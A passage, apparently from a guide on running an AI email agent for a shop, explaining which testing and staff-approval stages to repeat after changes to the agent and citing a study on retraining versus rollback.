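How many stages to repeat depends on the change. If only the greeting changes, rerunning the permanent tests is probably enough. If the return rules change, staff should also approve the agent's drafts on returns for a while. The agent should start again in shadow mode if it gets a new model, which can behave differently on any email, or a new power, such as cancelling orders.

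Going through every stage also leaves the old version making its mistakes for longer. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of updating prediction models on 13 streams of data. When retraining was weighted no more heavily than a single wrong prediction, skipping the limited release gave better overall results on 11 of the 13. However, the calculation weights all wrong predictions equally, and the shop's errors aren't equally serious. If the current agent is inventing a return rule, the shop can immediately send all emails about returns to staff and still test the repair in stages.
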